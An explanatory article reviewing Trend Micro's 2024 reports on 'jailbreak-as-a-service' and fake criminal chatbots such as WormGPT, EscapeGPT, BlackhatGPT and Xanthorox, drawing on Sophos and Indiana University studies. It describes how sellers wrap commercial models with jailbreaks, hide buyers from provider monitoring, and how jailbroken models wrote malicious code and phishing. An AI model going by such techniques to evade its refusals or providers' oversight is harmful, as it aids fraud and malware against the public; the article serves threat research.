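# Trend Micro's 2024 findings on jailbreak-as-a-service and fake "criminal GPTs"

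## What Trend Micro reported in 2024

In May and July 2024, Vincenzo Ciancaglini and David Sancho, researchers at the security company Trend Micro, reported that criminals seemed to have given up training their own language models. Instead, criminals were selling one another access to ordinary commercial chatbots, chiefly ChatGPT, along with a way to bypass the chatbot's refusals and a promise of anonymity. The researchers named this trade "jailbreak-as-a-service". Many rival products advertised as chatbots built for crime looked like scams to the researchers.

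### Models, refusals and accounts

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system, trained on large amounts of text, that answers written requests. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes pre-training, in which the model learns patterns from a very large body of data, as the first stage of development and the one that needs the most computing power. In fine-tuning, a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset, which costs far less than training one from the start. Criminals could use either method to make a custom criminal model, meaning one they have trained or fine-tuned for crime themselves and run under their own control.

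The models behind ChatGPT and Google's Gemini are commercial models, which run on their providers' servers. People reach them through an account, and other software reaches them through an application programming interface (API), with an API key that identifies the account holder, who is billed for the use. The provider can therefore monitor use and cut it off. The developer of an open-weight model instead publishes its parameters, the numbers set by training, so anyone with suitable hardware can download the model and run it without the developer's oversight. Some open-weight models circulate in "uncensored" versions, which refuse few or no requests.

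Providers train commercial models to refuse requests that look harmful, partly through further training that Bengio and colleagues call safety fine-tuning. This training gives the model a tendency to refuse, which some inputs can overcome. Such inputs are called jailbreaks. Any given jailbreak may soon stop working because providers disable the ones they learn of, but users devise new ones.

Sellers can package a jailbreak in a wrapper, which is software that passes a user's requests to someone else's model, usually with added instructions, and returns the answers. Buyers see the wrapper's name and logo but not the backend model that produces the answers, so they can learn little about what the product is from its advertising.

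A jailbreak gets around a chatbot's refusals, but the criminal is still using an account with the provider. Ciancaglini and Sancho (2024) wrote in their May report, *Back to the Hype*, that criminals were generally wary of using ChatGPT directly "for fear of being tracked and exposed". This fear had a recent basis, because in February 2024 OpenAI had announced in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) that it had terminated accounts associated with state-affiliated hackers. Ciancaglini and Sancho told SecurityWeek, in *Criminal Use of AI Growing, But Lags Behind Defenders* (2024), that providers could profile criminal groups in the same way, using the content of their questions and the IP addresses they came from, though less easily because such groups send fewer requests.

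Court records have since given criminals more reason for caution. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2025) discussed the first known US federal search warrant asking OpenAI for user data. Investigators were trying to identify the administrator of several child abuse sites, who had described his ChatGPT prompts to an undercover agent. In another case, the FBI already had a suspect and used a warrant to obtain that person's requests to the chatbot Grok from its maker, xAI (Stanford CIS, 2026). Under OpenAI's policy effective January 1, 2026 (OpenAI, 2025), US authorities need a warrant or its equivalent to get the content of a user's conversations, but only a subpoena or court order to get other account data. None of this was public in May 2024, when criminals' worry rested mostly on what providers could evidently do.

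### Three reports in a year

The 2024 claims update an earlier report, *Hype vs. Reality*, in which Sancho and Ciancaglini asked in August 2023 whether generative AI was disrupting the criminal underground as it was disrupting industry. They concluded that it was not. Hack Forums, an English-language hacking forum, had opened a section called "Dark AI", but most of the discussion there was about removing ChatGPT's restrictions or finding a criminal alternative to it. Sancho and Ciancaglini found no meaningful discussion of Llama or Falcon, two families of models that criminals could have downloaded and adapted.

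Trend Micro also reviewed eight named "criminal GPTs", meaning chatbots marketed to criminals as unrestricted, whatever model, if any, is behind them. It judged WormGPT "most likely the only example of an actual custom LLM" on Hack Forums and took the other seven to be wrappers or possible fakes. It guessed that criminals would sell each other ChatGPT with the jailbreak already built in, perhaps with an anonymous account included. At that point it saw only "glimpses" of such a service and could not tell whether the sellers delivered.

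The May 2024 report came out alongside a talk at the RSA Conference, a large security-industry meeting in San Francisco. In the talk, *Beyond the Hype*, Ciancaglini and Sancho presented their findings on the criminal underground. The written report makes four claims about chatbots, and the wording of each matters.

- Criminals "seem to have abandoned any attempt at training real criminal large language models" and were jailbreaking existing ones instead.
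- Jailbreaking had opened the market to "a new class of criminal services". Such a service offers an anonymized connection to a legitimate model (usually ChatGPT), full privacy, and a jailbreak that the seller guarantees and keeps up to date. EscapeGPT, LoopGPT and BlackhatGPT were the examples.
- Fraudulent offerings had increased in number. These were adverts that listed capabilities and showed no evidence for them, and the researchers added a reservation: "They look like scams, but they could also be botched projects."
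- Criminals lagged behind industry in adopting AI. In the SecurityWeek interview the researchers put this more strongly, as "way, way behind".

*Surging Hype*, by Sancho and Ciancaglini, followed within weeks, on July 30, 2024, according to Barcelona's *Cybercriminal abuse of generative AI on the rise*. It described a steady flow of adverts for new chatbots in criminal marketplaces on the messaging service Telegram. Sellers seldom said how these products worked, and the researchers wrote only that they believed "many of them" were front ends for jailbreak-as-a-service. Names that had vanished in 2023, including WormGPT, were on sale again, and it was unclear whether the new versions continued the old projects or only reused their names. New brands included DarkGemini, which could process pictures, and TorGPT, whose seller advertised image generation.

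In July the researchers reached a firmer conclusion than any in May, writing that "we have yet to see actual criminal LLMs". Most adverts for them, they wrote, were either jailbreak-as-a-service or outright scams. Read literally, this contradicts the earlier assessments of WormGPT, which the same two researchers had accepted as probably genuine in 2023 and described in May as something that "looked like" a genuine model. The wording may be loose, or it may refer only to the products on sale that summer. The report is also inconsistent about pace, as it opens with criminal abuse of generative AI developing "at a blazing pace" and closes with demand for criminal LLMs growing "slowly but steadily". Some of that difference comes from deepfakes (AI-made images, video or audio that imitate real people), the other subject of all three reports, where the researchers saw much faster change.

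### From one to none

Before 2024, Trend Micro's researchers had found only one product that looked like a custom model, and its seller stopped offering it on August 8, 2023, while the first report was still in preparation. The number of such products therefore fell from one to none between the 2023 and 2024 reports. The word "abandoned" suggests that a number of criminals had been training models and then stopped, but Trend Micro's record shows no such group.

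Ciancaglini and Sancho make the claim more precisely near the end of the May report, where they write that they had not seen any further attempt after WormGPT. This covers only what two observers saw over eight months, but it is useful because they were looking for such attempts and had good reason to publicize one. They were looking at things for sale, however, so their reports would not include a group that fine-tuned an open-weight model for its own use and had no need to advertise it. They also did not rule out another serious attempt.

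Summarizing their earlier work in the May report, the researchers wrote of criminal chatbots that "these bots are also specifically trained on malicious data", without attributing the claim to the sellers. The sentence contradicts the rest of the report unless it is read as the sellers' claim. The July report reprinted the passage, and Barcelona, writing for an insurance trade publication, then quoted it as one of the findings. A reader of that article could easily believe the opposite of what Trend Micro had concluded.

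### What the evidence consisted of

Sancho and Ciancaglini relied mainly on adverts, forum threads, Telegram posts and sellers' demonstration videos. The May report includes a table of the services they observed. They did not publish a sampling method, a full list of the forums and channels they searched, or a count of adverts or buyers, and they did not report buying any of the services. When they write "many", "most" or "increase", they are therefore giving their judgment as experienced observers, which nobody can check against a total.

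Some claims in Trend Micro's two 2024 reports are much better supported than others. There is strong evidence that jailbreak-as-a-service exists. The sellers of EscapeGPT and LoopGPT openly described their products as jailbreaks of existing models. For BlackhatGPT, the researchers connected to a web address visible in the seller's demonstration video and found an interface that sent a jailbreak to OpenAI's API. This is the only direct inspection of a chatbot that either report describes.

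The rise in fraudulent offerings is much harder to see. SecurityWeek lists seven products that Trend Micro had classed as potential scams, and all seven were already in the August 2023 report, though the list may be incomplete. In 2023 the researchers hypothesized that FraudGPT and three products sold alongside it were probably wrappers running on stolen accounts, but by May 2024 they classed the same four as potential scams. The May report cites FraudGPT as an offering without any demonstration, although the 2023 report had mentioned demonstration videos from its seller. The researchers evidently relied on impressions to distinguish bad wrappers from frauds, at least for products that nobody had bought and tried.

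The May report's claim that criminals have adopted LLMs more slowly than industry is plausible and fits what the researchers saw criminals discussing, but it remains an impression. The report cites a statistic that up to 92 percent of software developers were using LLMs, but gives no corresponding estimate for criminals.

Trend Micro also has a commercial interest, since it sells security products. Its July report ends by recommending the company's own Deepfake Inspector, a tool for spotting face-swapping in live video calls. That interest would normally lead a company to overstate threats, but the finding that criminals were mostly repackaging ChatGPT and cheating one another makes the threat look smaller. The conflict of interest is therefore less reason to doubt the chatbot claims than the deepfake warnings.

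### An independent look at the forums in 2023

Sophos, another security vendor, searched two Russian-language criminal forums, Exploit and XSS, and two English-language ones, Breach Forums and Hackforums. It published the results in *Cybercriminals can't agree on GPTs* in November 2023, between Trend Micro's first and second reports. Many of the posts about LLMs dealt with jailbreaks, and many others offered stolen ChatGPT accounts for sale. Six months later, Trend Micro described a service that combined the two. Sophos' press release, *At the Moment, Adversaries are Skeptical of AI for Cybercrime* (2023), said jailbreaks and stolen accounts made up a "majority" of posts, a stronger word than any in the study.

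Sophos found that two of the forums had fewer than 100 posts each on AI, against almost 1,000 on cryptocurrencies over a comparable period. Its researchers counted ten chatbots like WormGPT, though they found no sign of criminal intent behind at least one, PrivateGPT. Forum users often scorned the products. Some accused the makers of WormGPT and FraudGPT of fraud, and one warned others against paying for "basic gpt jailbreaks".

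The study supports Trend Micro's account of what criminals wanted in 2023 and of criminals' suspicion about what they were being sold. It came too early to test the claim that jailbreak-as-a-service had since become a separate category. Sophos worked independently and found that its results confirmed some of Trend Micro's, but the two companies read some of the same forums, and Sophos cautioned that the posts could not represent the views of criminals in general. *Cybercriminals still not fully on board the AI train (yet)*, Sophos' January 2025 follow-up, reported only three new chatbots of this type in a year. One had a dead link, one was apparently unfinished, and a forum user dismissed the third as no different from normal ChatGPT.

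## How jailbreak-as-a-service works: EscapeGPT, LoopGPT and BlackhatGPT

Ciancaglini and Sancho define jailbreak-as-a-service by its sellers' promises of anonymous access to a legitimate model, privacy and an up-to-date jailbreak. A product can therefore fit the definition even if its seller doesn't keep those promises.

The products themselves are simple wrappers. The two researchers described them to SecurityWeek as "basically proxy services".

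### From buyer to provider and back

A buyer first pays for access. According to Security Boulevard's *Exploring the World of AI Jailbreaks* (2023), an article by the security company SlashNext, some sellers took cryptocurrency and asked for no login. The buyer then types a request into the seller's web page. The seller's software adds the jailbreak and sends the text to the AI provider's API with an API key. The seller doesn't need its own model, because the provider's model writes the answer and the seller's software shows it to the buyer.

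The provider receives the whole text, including the jailbreak, and can see which account sent it. OpenAI's *Your data* explains that the company keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days by default. The provider normally cannot see who typed the request. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends, but does not require, that developers send a "safety identifier", a code that stays the same for each user, and a service that sells anonymity has no reason to send one.

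This protects the buyer only up to a point. If a request contains the buyer's email address or the name of an intended victim, the provider receives that too. The provider can also cut off the seller. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, which covers its most capable models for cybersecurity, a whole organization can lose access because of suspicious activity if the developer has not sent identifiers for individual users, so one careless buyer could end the service for everyone. These are OpenAI's rules as of late 2026. Sellers in 2023 did not face them in this form, but they already depended on an account that the provider could close.

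A buyer who avoids OpenAI for fear of being traced has to trust an anonymous criminal instead. The seller can see more about the buyer than OpenAI can: every request and answer, the payment, and the buyer's IP address unless the buyer hides it. The seller can also keep records, which police could seize.

Buyers must also trust the seller about which model they are getting, and recent evidence from a related market suggests that this trust is often misplaced. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited "shadow APIs", which are unofficial resellers of access to commercial models, and found that model substitution was widespread among the ones it covered. One reseller's "GPT-5" appeared from its answers to be GLM-4-9B, a much cheaper model. The paper mainly advises buying access directly from the provider, which criminal customers are trying to avoid.

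Ciancaglini and Sancho did not establish whose accounts the sellers used. They told SecurityWeek that the anonymized access came "probably through stolen accounts" but published no evidence for this. If they were right, the provider's records would lead first to the account's owner, who might also be paying the bill, and the seller would lose access once the owner noticed the theft.

### The Malla study

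Trend Micro's researchers mostly looked at products from the outside. A team at Indiana University obtained and tested such products, and presented the results at the USENIX Security conference in August 2024. The paper, *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024), takes its title from the team's word for malicious applications built on LLMs. The team collected 13,353 listings from nine underground marketplaces and forums, covering November 2022 to October 2023. After filtering these with GPT-4 and checking the results by hand, they had 25 adverts for 14 services, from 11 sellers.

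The team asked each seller for a free copy before offering to pay. It obtained nine working samples, two free and seven bought, while other purchases failed. It also searched two public platforms, Poe and FlowGPT, for free or openly available chatbots and found 198 that would produce malicious content.

Twenty-five adverts is a small number for nine sites. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a later study that searched three forums for the names of uncensored models, also found only 32 relevant listings among 16,106. Of those 32, 62.5 percent promoted products built on such models. The two searches used different terms, so comparing them cannot show whether the trade grew. Neither search can show how many people bought.

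### EscapeGPT

EscapeGPT went on sale in August 2023 for $64.98 a month. Its advert on Hack Forums had "jailbreak" in the title, and its seller claimed it was cheaper than WormGPT and worked better. By September 2023 its developer had confirmed to SlashNext that it was an interface to a jailbroken public model. Jailbreak-as-a-service was therefore visible within weeks of Trend Micro's first report, about eight months before the company named it.

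Lin and colleagues tested the claim independently by inspecting the network traffic between their browser and EscapeGPT's server. One field named the model as GPT-3.5, and another named a jailbreak. This was a strong clue but not proof, because the seller controlled the server and could have passed the request to any model.

They therefore compared EscapeGPT's answers with those of known models. They gave six candidate models the same 20 requests for malicious code, repeating them at different randomness settings until they had 15,114 responses. They then trained a classifier to recognize which model had written a response. On responses it had not seen, it scored 0.87 on both precision (how often its attribution to a model was right) and recall (how many of a model's responses it identified). It attributed EscapeGPT's output to GPT-3.5.

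This kind of classifier has to pick one of its candidates, even if the right answer is not among them. Ciancaglini and Sancho wrote that EscapeGPT and LoopGPT were advertised as jailbreaks of "services like GPT-3 or GPT-4", but GPT-4 was not a candidate, so the classifier alone could not have ruled it out. The classifier's result, the traffic and the developer's admission together make GPT-3.5 by far the most likely backend.

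The paper's table of services nevertheless lists EscapeGPT's infrastructure as "Uncensored LLM". The team uses that term for models that answer anything without filtering, and gives GPT-3.5 as an example of the opposite. In the slides for their conference talk, Lin and colleagues headed the same column "Claimed Infrastructure", so the label seems to record what the seller said. If so, the seller was less candid than Trend Micro's account suggests, offering a "jailbreak" in the title and an uncensored model in the description.

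Buyers may not have gotten much for their money. Lin and colleagues got EscapeGPT to reveal part of its hidden instructions, which resembled a jailbreak already posted on a public website. They also tested a collection of public jailbreaks on GPT-3.5 and found 96 that still worked. A criminal willing to search could therefore have found a jailbreak for free. This fits SlashNext's conclusion that anonymity was the only real advantage these products offered.

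Sellers could also keep their promise of an up-to-date jailbreak only while they stayed in business. The site hosting EscapeGPT had shut down by March 2024, and the seller had announced the closure without giving a reason. Ciancaglini and Sancho still described EscapeGPT in the present tense two months later. Only four of the nine services the Indiana team had sampled were working by then, partly because OpenAI had retired some of the models behind them.

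### BlackhatGPT

BlackhatGPT cost $199 a month, the highest price in the Malla study and about three times that of EscapeGPT. Its seller presented it as an entirely new criminal model and published videos of it writing malicious code and scam scripts. Ciancaglini and Sancho discovered that the address in one video led to a wrapper around OpenAI's API.

On that evidence, BlackhatGPT and EscapeGPT worked in the same way, and the visible difference was the disguise. The asking prices do not show that the disguise was worth $134 a month, because they do not show that anyone paid them. Trend Micro also inspected only what ran in the demonstration, not what customers received. Lin and colleagues paid for BlackhatGPT but never got access. Its sales page was still online in June 2024.

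### LoopGPT and the public platforms

LoopGPT's seller, like EscapeGPT's, openly offered a jailbreak and promised privacy, but built it on FlowGPT, a public website where anyone can make a chatbot by choosing a model and writing standing instructions for it. Li, Han and colleagues (2024) report in *FlowGPT* that the site opened in February 2023, had more than 100,000 chatbots, and received 4.21 million visits in June 2024. In December 2023 they examined 165 chatbots from its home page without logging in. Most were games, characters and work tools. Fifteen had no particular subject, and many of those were advertised as jailbreaks.

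Such sites had hosted malicious chatbots for more than a year when Ciancaglini and Sancho called LoopGPT's use of one "a novel approach". Lin and colleagues dated the earliest malicious chatbot they found on FlowGPT to February 27, 2023, less than three weeks after the site opened. The seller of another product, XXXGPT, kept a demo on Poe, a similar platform run by Quora, from July 2023 until at least March 2024.

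LoopGPT only partly fits Trend Micro's definition. It had the legitimate model and the jailbreak, but its seller could not guarantee anyone's privacy because the seller controlled neither the server nor its logs. The model's provider would presumably see FlowGPT's account and not the user's, which gives the user some distance. But the user's requests still pass through FlowGPT, an ordinary company that can keep records and answer a court order.

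If anonymity is optional, the definition covers every jailbroken chatbot on a public site, including free ones made for amusement. Requiring anonymity would exclude LoopGPT, even though Trend Micro used it as an example, but this stricter reading seems more useful because it separates a criminal trade from a much larger public hobby. Lin and colleagues make a similar distinction between "services", which people sell for profit, and "projects", which anyone can use. LoopGPT is not among their 14 services, and Trend Micro gives no price for it, so it looks more like a project advertised to criminals.

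Of the 198 projects that Lin and colleagues identified, 125 were on Poe and 73 on FlowGPT. According to the platforms' own pages, 196 ran on commercial models (174 on GPT-3.5, six on GPT-4 and 16 on versions of Anthropic's Claude) and two on an uncensored model. This agrees with Trend Micro's account of people jailbreaking existing models instead of training new ones, although the makers could choose only from the models that each platform offered.

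Lin and colleagues set a low bar for inclusion. They picked out suspicious chatbots with a classifier for "not safe for work" text, then gave each one malicious requests three times and counted it if at least one answer was usable. On FlowGPT, the projects averaged about 10,600 uses each, against about 3,800 for a comparison group of 100 popular chatbots. The usage figures do not show what people asked for. Lin and colleagues treat the gap as a sign of alarming misuse, but it may equally reflect curiosity or demand for sexual content.

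Lin and colleagues reported the projects to Poe and FlowGPT in late 2023. Poe asked for their names, but FlowGPT did not reply. In March 2024, 87 of the 125 projects on Poe and 63 of the 73 on FlowGPT were still available.

### What the products could do in 2023

Lin and colleagues tested their nine samples with 31 requests, taken mainly from the sellers' advertising, and put each request to each service three times. The models behind these services date from 2023 or earlier, so the results are a poor guide to what a wrapper around a current model could do.

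EscapeGPT did best at code. About 67 percent of its responses to requests for malicious code contained code that compiled, meaning it was well-formed enough to run, compared with 5 percent for XXXGPT. The scanning service VirusTotal flagged none of EscapeGPT's compiled code. A higher price did not guarantee better results. BadGPT cost $120 a month, nearly twice as much as EscapeGPT, but did worse on all three tasks tested: code, phishing emails and phishing websites.

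The team warns that these scores measure the quality of the output, not whether it was effective or even malicious. Two security professionals reviewed 30 code samples, from both services and public projects, that had compiled and escaped detection, and judged four to be harmless.

In a harder test, the researchers set up a copy of VICIdial, an open-source system with two publicly documented vulnerabilities, and asked the services for programs to exploit them. The nine services produced 50 attempts, of which 22 compiled and none worked. More than a third of those 22 only printed a description of the vulnerability. The team then tried 39 compilable programs, including these 22, against WebGoat, a deliberately insecure training application. Seven succeeded, all from XXXGPT and BadGPT. EscapeGPT had the highest compilation rate, 67 percent, but none of the successes, so the share of programs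 that compile should not be taken as the share that are dangerous.

To test the phishing content, the researchers recruited people in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and kept 83 valid responses. Each participant judged a mix of phishing emails written by the chatbots, real phishing emails from before GPT-3.5, and genuine messages. Participants identified 78 percent of the chatbots' phishing emails and 69 percent of the older ones. They also identified 73 percent of the chatbots' phishing websites and 58 percent of the older ones. However, they were suspicious in general, and labeled more than a third of the genuine emails as phishing.

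The chatbots' phishing emails were easier to spot than ordinary ones, which may be partly because the requests steered the chatbots toward a cruder type of scam. About 77 percent of their emails urgently demanded personal information or similar action, compared with 30 percent of the older, ordinary ones, which more often invited the reader to call a number or open an attachment. The researchers also removed sender addresses and links, which people often use to recognize phishing, and caution that the results may not apply to a real inbox.

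Finally, the team looked for signs that criminals had used such output. VirusTotal had no earlier record of the malicious code the services had written, and none of 71 recent phishing emails or 36,343 phishing pages closely matched the samples. This is weak evidence that criminals had not used the services' output, because a chatbot can word the same scam differently each time. Lin and colleagues also acknowledge that they had few requests and limited public data to compare.

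## Telling custom models, disguised wrappers and scams apart

Sellers of criminal GPTs can deceive buyers about whether they will receive a working product and about which model it uses, so checking both helps to classify these products.

A custom criminal model sold honestly and an openly sold wrapper such as LoopGPT both work, and both run on the backend the seller describes. A disguised wrapper also works, but it runs on someone else's model while the seller claims to have built a new one. In a scam, the buyer gets nothing that works, whatever the seller claimed about the backend.

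The word "fake" can therefore describe either a wrapper sold as a custom model, which the buyer can still use to write phishing emails, or a scam, in which the seller takes the buyer's money and provides nothing that helps with crime. Anyone who counts disguised wrappers as scams will underestimate how many working tools are on sale.

Failure to deliver does not prove fraud, since a seller may have tried to build something and given up, which is why Ciancaglini and Sancho include a caveat about "botched projects". A product can also work one month and disappear the next while other people keep using its name to make sales.

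### WormGPT, the one likely custom model

WormGPT's developer announced on Hack Forums in March 2023 that he was building it, and released it in June. Sancho and Ciancaglini recorded prices of €100 a month, €550 a year and €5,000 for a private installation. The developer insisted that WormGPT was a fully customized system that did not depend on jailbreaking ChatGPT, which he called unreliable.

WormGPT's developer told Krebs on Security (2023), a cybercrime news site, that the service had used GPT-J 6B since its launch. GPT-J 6B is an open-weight model with about six billion parameters, small even for 2023. He said WormGPT's large dataset set it apart but declined to discuss where its models came from.

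The claim that WormGPT was based on GPT-J therefore rests on the seller's word. Sancho and Ciancaglini acknowledged that they did not know what data he had used for any fine-tuning. SlashNext tried the product in July 2023 and got a phishing email that its researcher called "remarkably persuasive". The email shows that WormGPT worked, but a jailbroken ChatGPT could have written the same one. The developer told Krebs on Security that WormGPT had "no difference from any other uncensored AI or even chatgpt with jailbreaks". In his closing statement, which Sophos quoted, he called it "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". He may only have been comparing the results, but he could also have been describing a wrapper.

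Later accounts sound more certain but offer no more evidence. Scientific American's *Criminal AI is Here* describes the training data as malware code, phishing templates and compromised business emails. Lin and colleagues give WormGPT as an example of a fine-tuned service, although they never obtained a copy. Trend Micro's "most likely" still seems about right, because a seller inventing a backend would probably have chosen something more impressive than GPT-J, and WormGPT's months of development fit its seller's story.

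In WormGPT's last weeks, the developer blocked requests about ransomware, financial crime and several other subjects, and tried to rebrand the service as "uncensored, not blackhat". When he closed it that August, he blamed media attention. One customer complained that his license had stopped working, and users on two forums called the project a scam.

### Seven suspected scams

On July 22, 2023, a Telegram channel called Cashflow Cartel began advertising an unnamed AI service for criminals at $90 a month and claimed it had more than 3,000 successful users. Within days the channel was offering FraudGPT, DarkBARD and DarkBERT by name for $90 to $110 a month. A fourth product, DarkGPT, cost $200 for lifetime access. The channel's administrator claimed to be only a reseller and never clearly described what each product did. By August all the offers had disappeared from the channel.

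Sancho and Ciancaglini doubted that these were new models, mainly because WormGPT had taken a team months to develop, which made it implausible that anyone had built four such systems at once. They also found no concrete proof that any of the four worked, only promotional material and videos from the seller.

The cost argument is a good reason to doubt that the four were custom models, but not to conclude that they were scams. A wrapper is cheap, and one seller could offer it under four names. Sancho himself, quoted in Silicon.eu's *Cybercriminal Trends and Hypes*, called the four "Jailbreaking-as-a-Service".

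Trend Micro's researchers doubted WolfGPT, XXXGPT and Evil-GPT largely because they found little beyond the adverts. For WolfGPT, they found one screenshot and some code, possibly unrelated, for a wrapper around ChatGPT's API. XXXGPT's seller had posted once on the forum XSS, where the researchers saw no user feedback. Sophos later found a user who had tried XXXGPT's demo and still got refusals.

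Evil-GPT cost $10, and a forum user who claimed to have tested it reported that it seemed to need an OpenAI key. Sancho and Ciancaglini concluded that it was "simply a wrapper tool" and might even be a bargain if it came with an anonymous key and a current jailbreak. Yet they discussed it under the heading "Other possibly fake LLMs", which makes sense if "fake" means that the product was not a custom model. In May 2024, SecurityWeek also listed Evil-GPT among seven products that Trend Micro considered potential scams. Sancho and Ciancaglini gave no new evidence that Evil-GPT did not work, so they may have blurred the distinction between a product that was not a custom model and one that did not work.

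### What happened when researchers tried to buy

The Indiana University team's attempts to obtain these products in 2023 gave results that often disagreed with Trend Micro's labels.

| Product | Trend Micro's view in May 2024 | Result of the Indiana team's attempt | Backend identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| WormGPT | Looked like a custom model | Paid, received nothing | None |
| BlackhatGPT | Disguised jailbreak | Paid, received nothing | None |
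| FraudGPT | Potential scam | Paid, received nothing | None |
| DarkBERT | Potential scam | Seller refused the sale | None |
| DarkBARD | Potential scam | No copy obtained | None |
| DarkGPT | Potential scam | Working copy, perhaps of another product | OpenAI's Davinci-003 |
| WolfGPT | Potential scam | Working copy | OpenAI's Davinci-002 |
| XXXGPT | Potential scam | Working copy | OpenAI's GPT-3.5 |
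| Evil-GPT | Potential scam | Working copy | OpenAI's Davinci-003 |

At least three of the seven potential scams were therefore working products. WolfGPT, XXXGPT and Evil-GPT were almost certainly the ones Trend Micro had seen, because Lin and colleagues cite adverts in the same Telegram channel and forums. The match is less certain for DarkGPT, because the version Lin and colleagues studied cost $0.78 for 50 messages, while Cashflow Cartel offered a lifetime subscription for $200. Sancho and Ciancaglini had also noticed an earlier DarkGPT on Hack Forums that might have been unrelated.

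The evidence for the backends is good. The researchers had the source code for WolfGPT and Evil-GPT, so they could see which OpenAI model each one called. XXXGPT's hosting page listed its model. For DarkGPT, they relied on a claim in its chat window, which matched their classifier's result.

Some of these products compared well with more expensive ones. About 57 percent of Evil-GPT's responses to requests for malicious code contained code that compiled, against 22 percent for the far more expensive BadGPT. All of WolfGPT's phishing emails passed a readability test, and two-thirds of its responses also got past a spam filter. The researchers attribute this partly to the responses being short and so containing fewer of the words that the filter checks for. WolfGPT's responses averaged 67 words, against 196 for the other services.

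WolfGPT and Evil-GPT also fall outside Trend Micro's July 2024 summary, in which most adverts were for jailbreak-as-a-service or scams. Neither product added a jailbreak to the user's request. They did not need one because they called older OpenAI models that Lin and colleagues class as uncensored. If Evil-GPT's buyers had to supply their own OpenAI keys, they got no anonymity, only a convenient way to use a model they could have accessed themselves.

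Buyers' opinions were a better guide than demos to whether a seller would deliver a working product. Lin and colleagues found consistently positive reviews for Evil-GPT, WolfGPT, DarkGPT and another service, FreedomGPT, and they obtained working copies of all four. Forum users reported scams involving WormGPT, FraudGPT, DarkBERT and DarkBARD, and the team obtained none of those. BlackhatGPT had demo videos but was also one of the failed purchases. However, sellers can plant reviews, and eight products are too few to establish a rule.

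The failed purchases are harder to interpret than the successful ones. DarkBERT's seller became alarmed when the researchers asked about its capabilities, but someone with a real product to protect might have reacted the same way. The sites for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BlackhatGPT promised to email access automatically once a cryptocurrency payment cleared, so a seller's suspicion is less likely to explain why those purchases failed. Those sites may have belonged to the original sellers, or to impostors using names the press had made famous.

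Trend Micro's claim that many criminal GPTs were scams is therefore plausible but poorly measured. Among the seven products, the evidence of a scam is strongest for FraudGPT, where there was a failed purchase as well as complaints from users. "Potential scam" was the wrong label for the three products that certainly worked, even if their sellers exaggerated what they were selling.

### The afterlife of WormGPT's name

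Lin and colleagues traced 84 payments made between July 20 and September 12, 2023, totaling $28,325, to one Bitcoin and one Ethereum address used by WormGPT. This is the best evidence that people spent money on a criminal GPT, but it is weaker evidence that they received one, because the period extends five weeks past WormGPT's closure and the researchers do not break down the total by date.

The amounts are also puzzling. The 27 Bitcoin payments averaged about $990, but the 57 Ethereum payments averaged $27, far below the monthly price of about €100. Lin and colleagues write that they checked the amounts against the services' prices, but they do not explain the small payments. The developer had told Krebs on Security that roughly 200 customers had paid by early August, so the two addresses may not have received the money from all his sales. Some of their income may also have gone to somebody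 else.

One WormGPT shop the team found advertised a "v4". By July 2024, Sancho and Ciancaglini had seen shops offering an "original" version 1, an "advanced" version 2 and an "ultimate" version 3, without explaining how they differed. DarkBERT had also reappeared, sharing its name with a security company's legitimate model for analyzing dark-web text.

The security company Cato Networks later examined two more products on BreachForums, keanu-WormGPT and xzin0vich-WormGPT. According to TechRepublic's *Two WormGPT Clones That Use Grok and Mixtral Found in Underground Forum*, one used xAI's Grok and the other Mistral's Mixtral. "WormGPT" had become a brand name for products built on different models, so a finding about one may not apply to another.

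### Xanthorox

The best-documented later case is Xanthorox, which its creator announced on a private Telegram channel in October 2024 and advertised on darknet forums from February 2025. He claimed to have built his own models and to run them on his own servers, without any API from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. But Scientific American reported that he had admitted on Telegram to using versions of Anthropic's Claude and the Chinese model DeepSeek. A subscription first cost $200 a month and then $300, and the magazine reported at least 13 sales by the time the price rose.

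This time Trend Micro's researchers tested the product themselves. In *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*, Sancho, Ciancaglini and Gariuolo found that Xanthorox wrote clear and effective code for two malicious tasks, so it was not a scam. It was still a disappointing product, because its internet access didn't work, despite a switch for it in the interface, and it didn't know about reasonably recent vulnerabilities.

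To find the backend, the researchers first examined the chatbot's hidden instructions. They retrieved the same text several times, sometimes without asking for it, so it was probably genuine. Much of it consisted of instructions to ignore restrictions. This is evidence against a model built for crime, which should not need a jailbreak. But the text does not identify the provider, because someone running an ordinary open-weight model at home might use similar instructions.

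Xanthorox's responses also repeatedly described it as based on Google's Gemini Pro. This is poor evidence because a language model has no reliable way to identify which model it is, and its training text or instructions may contain another model's name. Repeating the question does not help much, since the same error can produce the same answer each time.

Sancho and colleagues also inferred from the chatbot's answers that it used Gemini Pro 1.0 and that its creator had fine-tuned the model. They based the first inference on its stated limit of 72,000 tokens (pieces of text) at once, but didn't explain why that number pointed to that version. The second rested on the chatbot's summary of its supposed fine-tuning data, which seemed to be aimed mostly at removing restrictions and giving it a flirtatious personality. A model can easily generate a false summary of this kind, so the evidence for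 fine-tuning is much weaker than the evidence for a jailbreak.

If Xanthorox's backend was Gemini, the claim that it was self-hosted was false. The researchers note that Gemini models run on Google's infrastructure. Google offers a separate family, Gemma, for people who want to run a model themselves. The researchers also note that Xanthorox might use several backends.

After Trend Micro sent Google its findings, Google investigated and confirmed that Xanthorox "was accessing our models". This is much stronger evidence because Google can examine its own records, which neither the researchers nor the chatbot could do, and it had little to gain from admitting that its models powered a tool for criminals. Google did not specify a version of Gemini in its statement, mention fine-tuning or rule out other providers.

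In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that Xanthorox ran on several commercial and third-party AI products, including Gemini, rather than being a custom AI. Its creator had combined these products with four open-source tools, using a standard method of connecting models to outside software, to make an agent that could carry out multi-step tasks. This confirmed Trend Micro's suspicion that Xanthorox used multiple backends. It also makes the creator's earlier remark about Claude and DeepSeek more believable, although the group did not name the other models.

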